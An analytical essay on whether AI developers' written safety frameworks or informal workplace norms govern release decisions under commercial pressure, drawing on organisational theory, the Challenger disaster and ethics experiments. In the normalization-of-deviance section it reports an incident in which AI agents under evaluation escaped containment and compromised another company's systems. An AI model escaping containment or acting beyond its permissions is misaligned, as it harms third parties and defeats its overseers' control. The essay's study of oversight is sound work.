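# Written safety commitments and informal norms at AI developers: which governs decisions under commercial pressure

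## Safety frameworks, working norms and how a release is decided

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. Examples are the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies adopted their frameworks voluntarily, although some laws now impose duties related to such frameworks.

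The people who build and test models also follow unwritten expectations about how fast to move, whose opinion to trust and how firm a launch date is. On most days these expectations agree with the written safety rules. The two conflict when a safety rule would delay a launch that customers are waiting for or that a rival is about to beat. It is hard to establish which of them then governs the decision, partly because the written rules leave a good deal to the judgement of the people who apply them.

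### What a framework contains

Frameworks differ in detail but have four main parts: capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger precautions), tests of whether a model has reached one (called evaluations), safeguards, and conditions for halting.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research itself). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented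 routes. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human involved.

The evaluations come in two forms. Automated tests run on every covered model before deployment, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and take more resources. In these, experts attack the model or outside specialists run laboratory studies. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing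 as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A company can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or restricting who gets access. It can also limit the model's permissions and watch its actions in case the model acts harmfully on its own. Separate security controls protect the model from theft.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the promise also covers development. The document's strictest sentence commits OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

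### One release, step by step

OpenAI's safety framework applies to every new frontier model the company wants to sell. It also applies to systems that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. When coverage is unclear, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company.

The automated tests come first, and their results go to the group in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's framework does not name the team that must write the report, so responsibility for it depends on the company's internal structure, which can change without outsiders necessarily being able to tell. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

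The group can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. Test scores alone do not settle the finding, since OpenAI also calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a Safeguards Report. The report describes how the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, which safeguard addresses each route to that harm, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains, and where the evidence is weak. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The written rule itself takes disruption into account, since OpenAI asks the group to keep such requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

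The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. It also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster".

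The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can demand reports, review decisions and reverse them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate structure, describes this as supposedly amounting to an effective right of approval, including a power to halt releases. But the framework does not require the committee to vote before a launch. Leadership's own decision is the only binding release gate in OpenAI's chain, meaning the only point that a model may not pass until named people have approved it on stated grounds.

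OpenAI took a model called Astra through this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Outsiders mostly see the outcome of this process and seldom the argument behind it. *Path to Astra*, for example, is fairly detailed on tests and safeguards but does not disclose what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether leadership agreed.

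*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique that otherwise finds the 2025 text more clearly thought out than its predecessor, argues that the framework doesn't commit the company to a great deal. It objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. This seems right about the wording. "Sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, so two honest reviewers could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the model has passed. The rule still imposes some constraints, because somebody has to write the report and put their name to the decision, and launching a High model with no safeguards at all would be a plain breach.

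### Anthropic's policy, and the versions in force

Anthropic's main assessment is a Risk Report, which staff write every three to six months under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If Anthropic launches a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must produce a separate risk analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are normally told afterwards, but they must approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway.

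The larger difference is in the promise to stop. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors and involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's halting rule is broader, but the executive who applies it may accept the remaining risk.

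Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to meet new legal requirements, it called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but no version 3 seems to have followed by mid-November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards released with the model on 17 November, still follows the 2025 categories. The findings from it that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) use the High and Critical levels as before.

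Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026. It was the fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February, so a newer version may soon replace it.

### Formal and informal control

Everything described so far is formal control, which steers people's work through written rules, required approvals, measured targets and sanctions. Informal control steers it through shared values, habits, example and peer pressure. An informal norm is an unwritten expectation that colleagues and managers enforce by approving or disapproving of what people do.

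Both formal and informal controls can favor either safety or speed. A sales target is a formal control, and it can push a team to release sooner. An engineer who stays late to rerun a suspicious test because people on that team do that is responding to an informal control.

Three norms matter most for a release, and all of them would be familiar in any office. One is that nobody treats the launch date as movable. The date may well be in a written plan, but this shared assumption is what gives it force. Evaluators plan their work backwards from it. Testers have to explain why they need two more weeks, but not how they managed to finish on time, so they can end up cutting tests short without a manager ordering it.

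Another norm is to trust colleagues' judgement. A reviewer with one evening to read a long report will rely on the summary, particularly if its writer has been right before. Laboratories could hardly function without this trust, since nobody can repeat everyone else's work. But it also means that several people can pass on a weak result without any of them examining it.

The most influential norm is probably the one that determines who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, the same test results can lead to opposite decisions depending on whether doubters must show that the model is dangerous or the launch team must show that it is safe. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The August finding on Astra fits that pattern.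 But the Preparedness Framework contains no general rule requiring this practice, so a less cautious one could take its place.

Written rules and informal norms usually interact when a rule requires a judgement, whether about what "sufficiently" means or about the evidence as a whole, because people's norms influence how they judge. OpenAI also lets any employee report a suspected violation and, subject to limits for sensitive information, request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Whether people use such a channel when a launch is days away depends a good deal on what they expect their colleagues to think of them.

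### What it means for a rule to govern

A rule governs a decision if the decision would have been different without it. This counterfactual test requires more than compliance. Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model before a certain safeguard is ready, and the company waits. If it would have waited anyway because customers had threatened to leave over security, the company complied with the rule, but the rule did not govern its decision. A rule may also have influenced a launch that goes ahead on schedule, if engineers built a safeguard months earlier only because they knew the framework would require it.

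We can test norms the same way, by asking whether the company would still have launched that day if no one there had believed the date was fixed.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have decided without a rule, so evidence of the rule's effect is always indirect. Useful evidence includes what the decision-makers wanted before anyone raised the rule, whether they cited it at the time or only afterwards, and what they gave up by delaying. Anthropic provides a small piece of indirect evidence about itself when it says it publishes safety goals partly as a "forcing function" for work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities and would otherwise be hard to resource. The company evidently expects that some of this work would not get done without the public goals.

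If a rule and a norm would each have been enough to stop a launch, removing either one changes nothing, and the test oddly implies that neither governed. Astra comes close to this. OpenAI attributed its slowdown that summer both to preliminary evidence of Critical ability, which made the framework apply, and to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which might have prompted a pause even at a company with no framework. It is hard to tell from such a case which influence is stronger, so the informative cases are those in which the rule and the deadline conflict.

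### Five outcomes when rule and deadline collide

A framework might require a safeguards test that takes ten working days when the launch is six working days away. The company has five options.

1. It follows the rule at a cost. The test takes ten days and the launch moves.
2. It meets the rule in letter while compressing the work. The testers finish in six days by working nights and dropping the repeat runs, and the report arrives on time with every heading filled in.
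3. It breaks the rule, and launches with the test missing or unfinished.
4. It rewrites the rule, so that this model no longer needs the test, or needs a shorter one.
5. It is more cautious than the rule requires. The test comes back clean after ten days and the company holds the model for another month.

There is a strong presumption that a written rule governed a decision only when the company followed it against its commercial interest, and even then something else may have caused the decision. When a company shortens a required test to meet a deadline, it produces a report because of the rule, but the report's contents depend on the deadline. Outsiders are least likely to detect this outcome because the paperwork looks the same as it would for a full test. When a company is more cautious than the rule requires, this suggests that something other than the text influenced it, perhaps a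 norm of care or fear of a scandal.

Rewriting is the most ambiguous of the five. A company that amends a rule instead of ignoring it, which would have been less work, shows that the rule had some influence. But the model still ships on the day the company wanted. Companies also revise frameworks because they have learned something, so how to interpret a revision depends on its timing and motive.

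Safety frameworks permit some decisions that look like breaches. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group without breaking the company's framework, because OpenAI gave leadership the final say. The framework also lets the company lower its required safeguards when a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Using that clause would comply with the framework, though to a customer or competitor it might look the same as giving in to commercial pressure.

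## Why practice departs from written rules: theories of organisation

A manager can decide to break a company's safety rule, or the company can drift away from it without anyone inside noticing. Sociologists, economists and accident researchers have studied both since the 1950s, mostly in factories, schools and spacecraft programmes. Few of them had AI developers in mind, so applying their theories to a model launch is an extrapolation. It is still useful because the theories differ on which parts of a safety framework are likely to hold under pressure.

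### Whose rule it is

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied a gypsum mine and factory for *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) and sorted their rules by whose interests they served. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) gives an example of each kind. "Representative" rules serve both managers and workers, as safety rules often do. "Punishment-centered" rules let one side sanction the other where their interests conflict, like a rule against taking company property home. Both sides ignore "mock" rules, like no-smoking rules in the 1950s. According to *Patterns of Bureaucracy*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Gouldner's book, workers can also impose punishment-centered rules on a reluctant management.

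On Gouldner's account, a safety framework could change from a rule everyone supports to one that somebody has to impose, even if its wording stays the same. While no model is near a capability threshold, a rule about halting disrupts nobody's work, and everyone can support it. If a model crosses the threshold two weeks before launch, the rule disrupts the launch team's plans and works only if somebody can impose it. OpenAI's safety reviewers cannot, since leadership makes the final decision. Support for a rule before it disrupts anyone's work is therefore poor evidence of what will happen when it does. If a launch team kept defending a rule that had delayed its launch, that would be evidence against Gouldner's account.

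Adler and Borys object that the conflict often results from a badly made rule. They describe a company certified to ISO 9000, an international quality standard, where engineers wrote the procedures, workers had to sign them like contracts, and covert workarounds were widespread. At NUMMI, a California car plant run on Toyota's methods, workers and supervisors wrote very detailed procedures together, and treated a departure from them as a sign that either the worker needed training or the procedure needed changing. If this carries over to AI, evaluators who helped design a ten-day test and know why it takes ten days will defend it harder than those who received it as a form to fill in.

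### When rules can control the work at all

Even a rule that everybody supports needs someone who can tell whether people are following it. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, the management scholar Ouchi (1979) compares two parts of a company that distributed parts. Its purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with 22 employees, while its warehouses needed about 1,400 employees, some 150 of them managers. The buyers could collect competing bids and compare prices, so they could rely on the market for most of the checking. A warehouse foreman had to watch people work and compare what they did with written rules, which takes far more labour.

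Ouchi added a third form of control, the "clan", a group whose members share values so thoroughly that they need little supervision. Which form suits a job depends on whether managers understand how the work produces its result and whether they can measure that result. Managers of a tin-can factory understand the process, so they can watch the steps. Those running a fashion boutique can't write rules for good buying, so they count sales instead. Managers of the Apollo moon programme could check both the steps and the result. Managers of a research laboratory can check neither, since no set of steps guarantees a discovery and a discovery's value may take decades to show. Ouchi thought laboratories therefore had to choose people carefully and rely on shared traditions.

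Judging whether a frontier model is safe to release is more like the work of Ouchi's laboratory than that of his tin-can factory. Nobody knows a procedure that guarantees safety, and developers learn whether a release leads to catastrophe too late to use the result. Shared values should therefore control much of the decision. But Ouchi also warned that clans, the organisations that rely on shared values, can drift a long way before anyone corrects them. They also cope badly with turnover and with newcomers of varied backgrounds, both of which a fast-growing AI company has.

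The sequel, *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980), also considers conflicting goals. Clans tolerate ambiguous performance only because their members share goals, and a safety team and a product team may stop sharing goals when they face a launch deadline. Ouchi speculated that control becomes purely ceremonial when performance is ambiguous and goals conflict.

This account may be too simple. Alvesson examined several case studies in *Transaction costs, clans and corporate culture* and concluded that mechanisms outside Ouchi's theory seemed to be at work. Ouchi also expected every real organisation to mix the three forms. Some parts of a release are quite easy to check, such as whether a Safeguards Report exists or whether a test score passed a cut-off set in advance. The more careful prediction is that written rules will hold for these parts and give way to shared judgement on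 whether safeguards are "sufficient". If newcomers and veterans consistently reached the same verdict on ambiguous evidence when given only the text, that would suggest the written rule can do more than Ouchi allowed.

### Policies for show, and policies that miss their aim

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures ceremonially, because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. These structures can get in the way of the actual work, so organisations keep a formal policy for outsiders to see while daily practice follows something else, which is called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan also expected such organisations to reduce their internal checks, since a serious inspection would expose the gap. Schools were a favourite example. As Ouchi summarised the argument, schools survive because society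 values the goals it believes they pursue, although nobody inside can verify that they do.

If AI developers decouple their written rules from practice, we would expect them to publish increasingly similar frameworks as governments and customers come to expect them, and to tie decisions only loosely to test results. OpenAI's silence about what its Safety Advisory Group recommended on Astra is consistent with this, but ordinary confidentiality could also explain it. Decoupling would not easily explain a company giving inspectors the power to embarrass it, or accepting a long delay that no outsider would have known to demand.

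A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone lying. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. They found that companies facing identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a company responded locally, without coordinating, some departures were intentional and others were unplanned. An AI developer's security, evaluation and product teams could each interpret a safety framework sensibly and still together produce a release that fits none of their interpretations.

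Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the usual picture of decoupling, in which a company does not carry out its policy, is too narrow. A company can also carry out a policy faithfully without achieving the policy's aim, which researchers call means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell link a shift towards this second kind to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which push organisations to do what their policies say. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company ran a test, but it is much harder to check whether the test detects danger. Better auditing may therefore close the gap between policy and practice while leaving the less visible gap between practice and its aim. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes a similar case about corporate social responsibility and calls for research on what companies'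 programmes achieve as well as on whether companies carry them out.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how this can happen even to people who are trying to be careful. Developers built a model to pick out high-risk patients for extra care, and used past healthcare costs to estimate how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias from the start, but they missed it because of the measure they chose. An AI laboratory could likewise complete every biological evaluation in its framework on time, but use questions that fail to distinguish a helpful model from a dangerous one. The company would then be following its written rule without controlling the risk. If independent attackers repeatedly failed to get past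 safeguards approved under the written rules, that would be good evidence that the rules were still serving their purpose.

### Measured work crowds out the rest

Honest staff can also neglect a rule's purpose because of what the company rewards. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employee divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other, even if the employee would willingly have done some of both for a flat salary.

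In a simple version of their model, where the employer cannot measure the second task at all, the best bonus rate on the first is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value to the company of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Say an extra hour spent on shipping is worth $1,000 to the company and an hour of careful testing is worth $1,500, and that each hour of shipping displaces 48 minutes of testing. The expression comes to 1,000 − 1,500 × 0.8, or −200. The company would do better with no shipping bonus at all, although shipping is valuable.

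Everyone at an AI developer can see whether a model launched on time, but hardly anyone can see whether a tester followed up a strange result. The theory therefore predicts that testers will cut follow-ups and repeat runs first, while still delivering the report. Counting evaluations would not solve this, since testers could respond by running many that take little effort. The theory also allows a role for informal norms, because people may keep doing unmeasured work if they care about it or if their colleagues would think less of them for skipping it. If teams with large rewards for speed did as much unrecorded checking as teams without them, that would be evidence against the theory.

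### *Challenger* and the moving standard

In all of these accounts, somebody gains from the departure or at least avoids a burden. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which people followed the procedures and believed they were acting safely. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

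In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced the decision to the preceding years, when engineers kept finding that hot gas had eroded O-rings that were not supposed to erode at all. Each time, NASA and its contractor followed much the same sequence. They noticed a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched. Vaughan rejected what scholars call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of violating a safety standard and choose to violate it.

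After the shuttle returned, engineers came to expect some erosion. They then compared the next, slightly worse case with the erosion they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard gradually come to seem acceptable because no disaster has followed. This loosening of the standard happened through the formal reviews themselves.

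Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by the last evening those urging caution had to show that it was unsafe. They had seen a worrying pattern but had too little data to prove the danger. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a series of accepted exceptions, each cited as precedent for the next. It would be evidence against the theory if a company tightened a standard after a long run of uneventful releases, with no accident or outside demand to prompt it.

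The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the same kind of movement more generally in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work inside three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, its workers are overloaded, or an accident happens. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do it. Both pressures tend to move work toward the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is.

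Multiple defences can hide movement towards the safety boundary, because weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. An evaluation team might shorten a test because it expects monitoring to catch misuse, while the monitoring team relaxes its alerts because the model has passed its tests. Each choice is reasonable if the other defence is at full strength. Rasmussen's remedy was to make the boundary visible and help people learn to cope near it, a different approach from writing more rules.

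The theory that organisations drift toward accidents is persuasive but hard to refute, because its supporters can say that any organisation that hasn't had an accident is still drifting toward one. It can be tested only where someone can measure the safety margin. If a laboratory's testing time grew from release to release while competition intensified, for example, drift would be the wrong description.

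### Normalization of deviance at AI laboratories

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to frontier AI, in what they believe is the first sustained attempt to do so. They identify four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance. Through "structural secrecy", the ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Finally, independent overseers become collaborators with those they oversee.

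They also cite two disasters besides *Challenger*. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators had become used to handling routine anomalies informally, and practice had moved far from the written procedures. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees acting on behalf of the US aviation regulator did much of the safety certification.

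Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms at AI companies at once. The companies race each other, treat benchmark results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and separate safety teams from product teams. They also write, apply and enforce their own frameworks, which the paper compares to Boeing's self-certification. The paper warns that the danger is no longer hypothetical, citing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems.

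The point about oversight is the best supported, because under OpenAI's public framework leadership appoints the reviewers and can overrule them. The claim that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA is much weaker, because the works cited for it are mostly about AI races in general and don't examine particular release decisions. OpenAI's cautious August finding on Astra is evidence against the claim for at least one step. But that finding was about capability, and the burden could still fall on the doubters when the safeguards are judged.

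A more basic difficulty is that all three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often those mechanisms end in failure, which matters a lot for judging how worried to be.

Suppose every organisation that has a disaster shows all four mechanisms. If 80% of comparable organisations that have had no disaster also show them, finding them at an AI laboratory multiplies the odds of disaster by only 1.25. If 10% do, it multiplies the odds by ten. We cannot tell from three disasters which figure is closer. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. That makes it more plausible that AI companies have them, but the more common they are, the less they help predict which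 companies will have an accident.

The evidence on whether habit overrides written rules lacks a comparison with organisations that kept to their standards under similar pressure. The *Challenger* case offers a partial one. NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and pressure alone cannot explain why it waited on some days and not on others.

Barkett and colleagues concede other differences. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is an anomaly. AI companies also know far more about this kind of failure than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

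One proposed test is that revisions to companies' frameworks should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, but should follow competitive events and grow more permissive if deviance is becoming normal. This is a good idea, but timing alone will not settle many cases. New test results tend to arrive with new models, which is also when competition is fiercest. A rival's release can also be safety information, because withholding a model protects people less once a similar one is available elsewhere. Judgments would have to depend largely on whether a revision made the framework stricter or more permissive, and on the reasons given for it.

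### A simple model of when a rule binds

Suppose instead that the people in charge do see the conflict and weigh their options. They can delay the launch, break the rule, or rewrite it. The rule binds only if delay is cheaper than both alternatives:

D < p × (F + R₁) + S₁ and D < K + R₂ + S₂

D is the cost of delay. In the cost of breaking the rule, p is the probability that outsiders detect the breach, F is the fine, R₁ is the loss of reputation if they do, and S₁ is the cost of staff resistance, such as resignations or refusals to sign a report. In the cost of rewriting the rule, K is the cost of the paperwork, R₂ is the loss of reputation from visibly weakening a promise, and S₂ is the cost of staff resistance. S₁ is not multiplied by p because employees can know about a breach that outsiders never detect.

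This table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. A three-week delay costs $20 million a week, the chance of detection is 30%, and rewriting costs $1 million in paperwork. The fine is $1 million, roughly the size of some current state penalties in the United States. Exposure of a breach would cost $250 million in lost business.

| Illustrative case | Delay | Breaking | Rewriting | Cheapest option |
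|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The fine is the only penalty | 60 | 0.3 | 1 | Break the rule |
| B. Reputation counts, and a rewrite costs 30 in lost trust | 60 | 75.3 | 31 | Rewrite the rule |
| C. As B, but a rewrite costs 70 in lost trust | 60 | 75.3 | 71 | Delay |
| D. As B, plus staff resistance of 25 to a breach and 35 to a rewrite | 60 | 100.3 | 66 | Delay |
| E. As D, but a rival is about to launch and delay costs twice as much | 120 | 100.3 | 66 | Rewrite the rule |

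A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would equal the cost of about eight hours of this delay, and a 30% chance of that fine would equal less than three. If breaking the rule had no other consequences, the fine would have to reach $200 million to cost the company as much as waiting. Even a fine that large would not make the company wait, because it could rewrite the rule for $1 million. Fines for breaking a framework do little unless weakening the framework is also expensive. Weakening it is expensive in case C because of how customers and the public would react, and in case D mostly because of the company's own staff.

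Staff matter still more when the company can rush the test. Outsiders would rarely spot a shortened test, so the chance of detection might be 2% instead of 30%. Breaking the spirit of the rule would then cost about $5 million in expected fines and lost reputation. With the $25 million of staff resistance from case D, the total would be $30 million, half the cost of waiting. The company would run the full test only if the testers' resistance to a rushed one would cost it more than about $55 million, or if they were willing to tell outsiders, which would raise the chance of detection.

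The model is weak because it assumes an amoral calculator, someone who knows a rule applies and compares the options, and Vaughan did not find such people at NASA. If reviewers have already come to regard a troubling result as normal, they see no breach to weigh against a delay, and a larger fine will not change their decision. Executives may also follow a rule because they think it is right, whatever the consequences. Delays at companies that could have cut safety work short with little penalty and without being noticed would suggest that the model leaves out something important.

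## Experiments on codes, time pressure and supervisors

At a real company, rules, deadlines and managers' attitudes tend to change together, so it is hard to tell from a case study which of them affected a decision. Experimenters can change one and hold the others steady. None of the experiments below involved AI company staff, and several are small, but they test the theories' assumptions about individuals fairly directly.

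### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide decisions in computing. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure.

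Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any answer, among students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would fail to detect a true difference of 15 percentage points roughly two times in three. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, against 50% of the others, and even that gap was not significant after a correction for testing many scenarios. The comparison group had also read a sentence about ethics, so the experiment suggests only that a code adds little to being told that the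 company cares about ethics, not that codes do nothing. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

A 2012 study of written promises by Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration before filling in a form instead of afterwards. In 2020 the same researchers reported that they could not replicate this result, and in 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted the original paper after outsiders found evidence of fabricated data in its field experiment.

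Unlike the ACM code, a safety framework names a test, a report and a person who must decide. The null result is a reason to doubt that reading a framework changes how staff behave, but it isn't much evidence about the effect of a release gate.

News stories may influence behavior more than principles do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

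### Being late

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to the next building and record a short talk. Some were to speak on careers for seminary graduates, and others on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim whom two religious men have passed by. Before each student left, an assistant told him that he was late, that the people next door were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

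The analysis covered 40 students. Five of the eight with time to spare helped (63%), as did ten of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and one of the ten who were late (10%). The late students were under only slight pressure. Somebody was waiting for them, but they lost no money and broke no rule by being late. This unwritten expectation is much closer to the norm that a launch date cannot move than to a commercial penalty. But the two extreme groups had only 18 students between them, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

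The study is at least as well known for a second finding, that preparing to speak about the parable did not make students significantly more likely to help. With the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% without it, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to +54 percentage points. A short blog post, *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), warns readers not to rely on the finding because the data do not seem to support it. That looks right, since the study was too small to show that a moral reminder has no effect.

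Darley and Batson varied both the reminder and the hurry, so their experiment came unusually close to testing a norm of care against a deadline. They scored each student's help from 0 to 5. Students with time to spare averaged 3.8 if they had read the parable and 1.7 if they had not. Late students averaged 1.0 with the parable and 0.5 without it. The statistical test found no significant interaction between the reminder and the hurry, and each average comes from only three to six students, so these results don't establish that the reminder worked only when students had time.

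The interviews afterwards are more useful for understanding why people hurried past. Almost all the late students remembered the man as possibly needing help, but some had not realized at the time that they faced an ethical decision. Others seem to have realized it and decided to go on, and they arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson attributed this to a conflict between helping the man and helping the experimenter, who was depending on the student to arrive. A tester who skips a repeat run the night before a launch may likewise be trying not to let colleagues down.

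Time pressure may also change how people respond to the prospect of losing money. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, describe a 2009 experiment in which Kern and Chugh presented the same kind of negotiation as either a possible loss or a possible gain. Negotiators facing a loss were more likely to lie and to seek inside information, but only when they were short of time. If this applies to AI developers, a rival's imminent launch is especially risky because it threatens a loss and shortens the time for review. Giving reviewers a few extra days might then help even if the commercial stakes stayed the same.

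### When a small penalty is worse than none

Rees and colleagues call it "ethical fading" when other concerns, such as winning or saving money, make people lose sight of the ethical side of a decision. A penalty can apparently cause this. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, ran three studies of dilemmas in which people chose whether to cooperate. In two of them, people who faced a weak penalty for not cooperating cooperated less than those who faced none. One of these two studies also suggested that this happened because the penalty led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. The remaining study supported the idea that whether people consider the strength of a penalty depends on which kind of decision they think they are making.

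A small fine barely affected the decision in the cost model set out earlier, but on Tenbrunsel and Messick's account it could make a breach more likely. An engineer who would have refused on principle to sign a misleading report might start comparing the fine with the cost of delay, and the company would then face less resistance from its staff. However, a company with lawyers is very different from individuals in a dilemma, and executives may regard a launch as a business decision with or without a fine.

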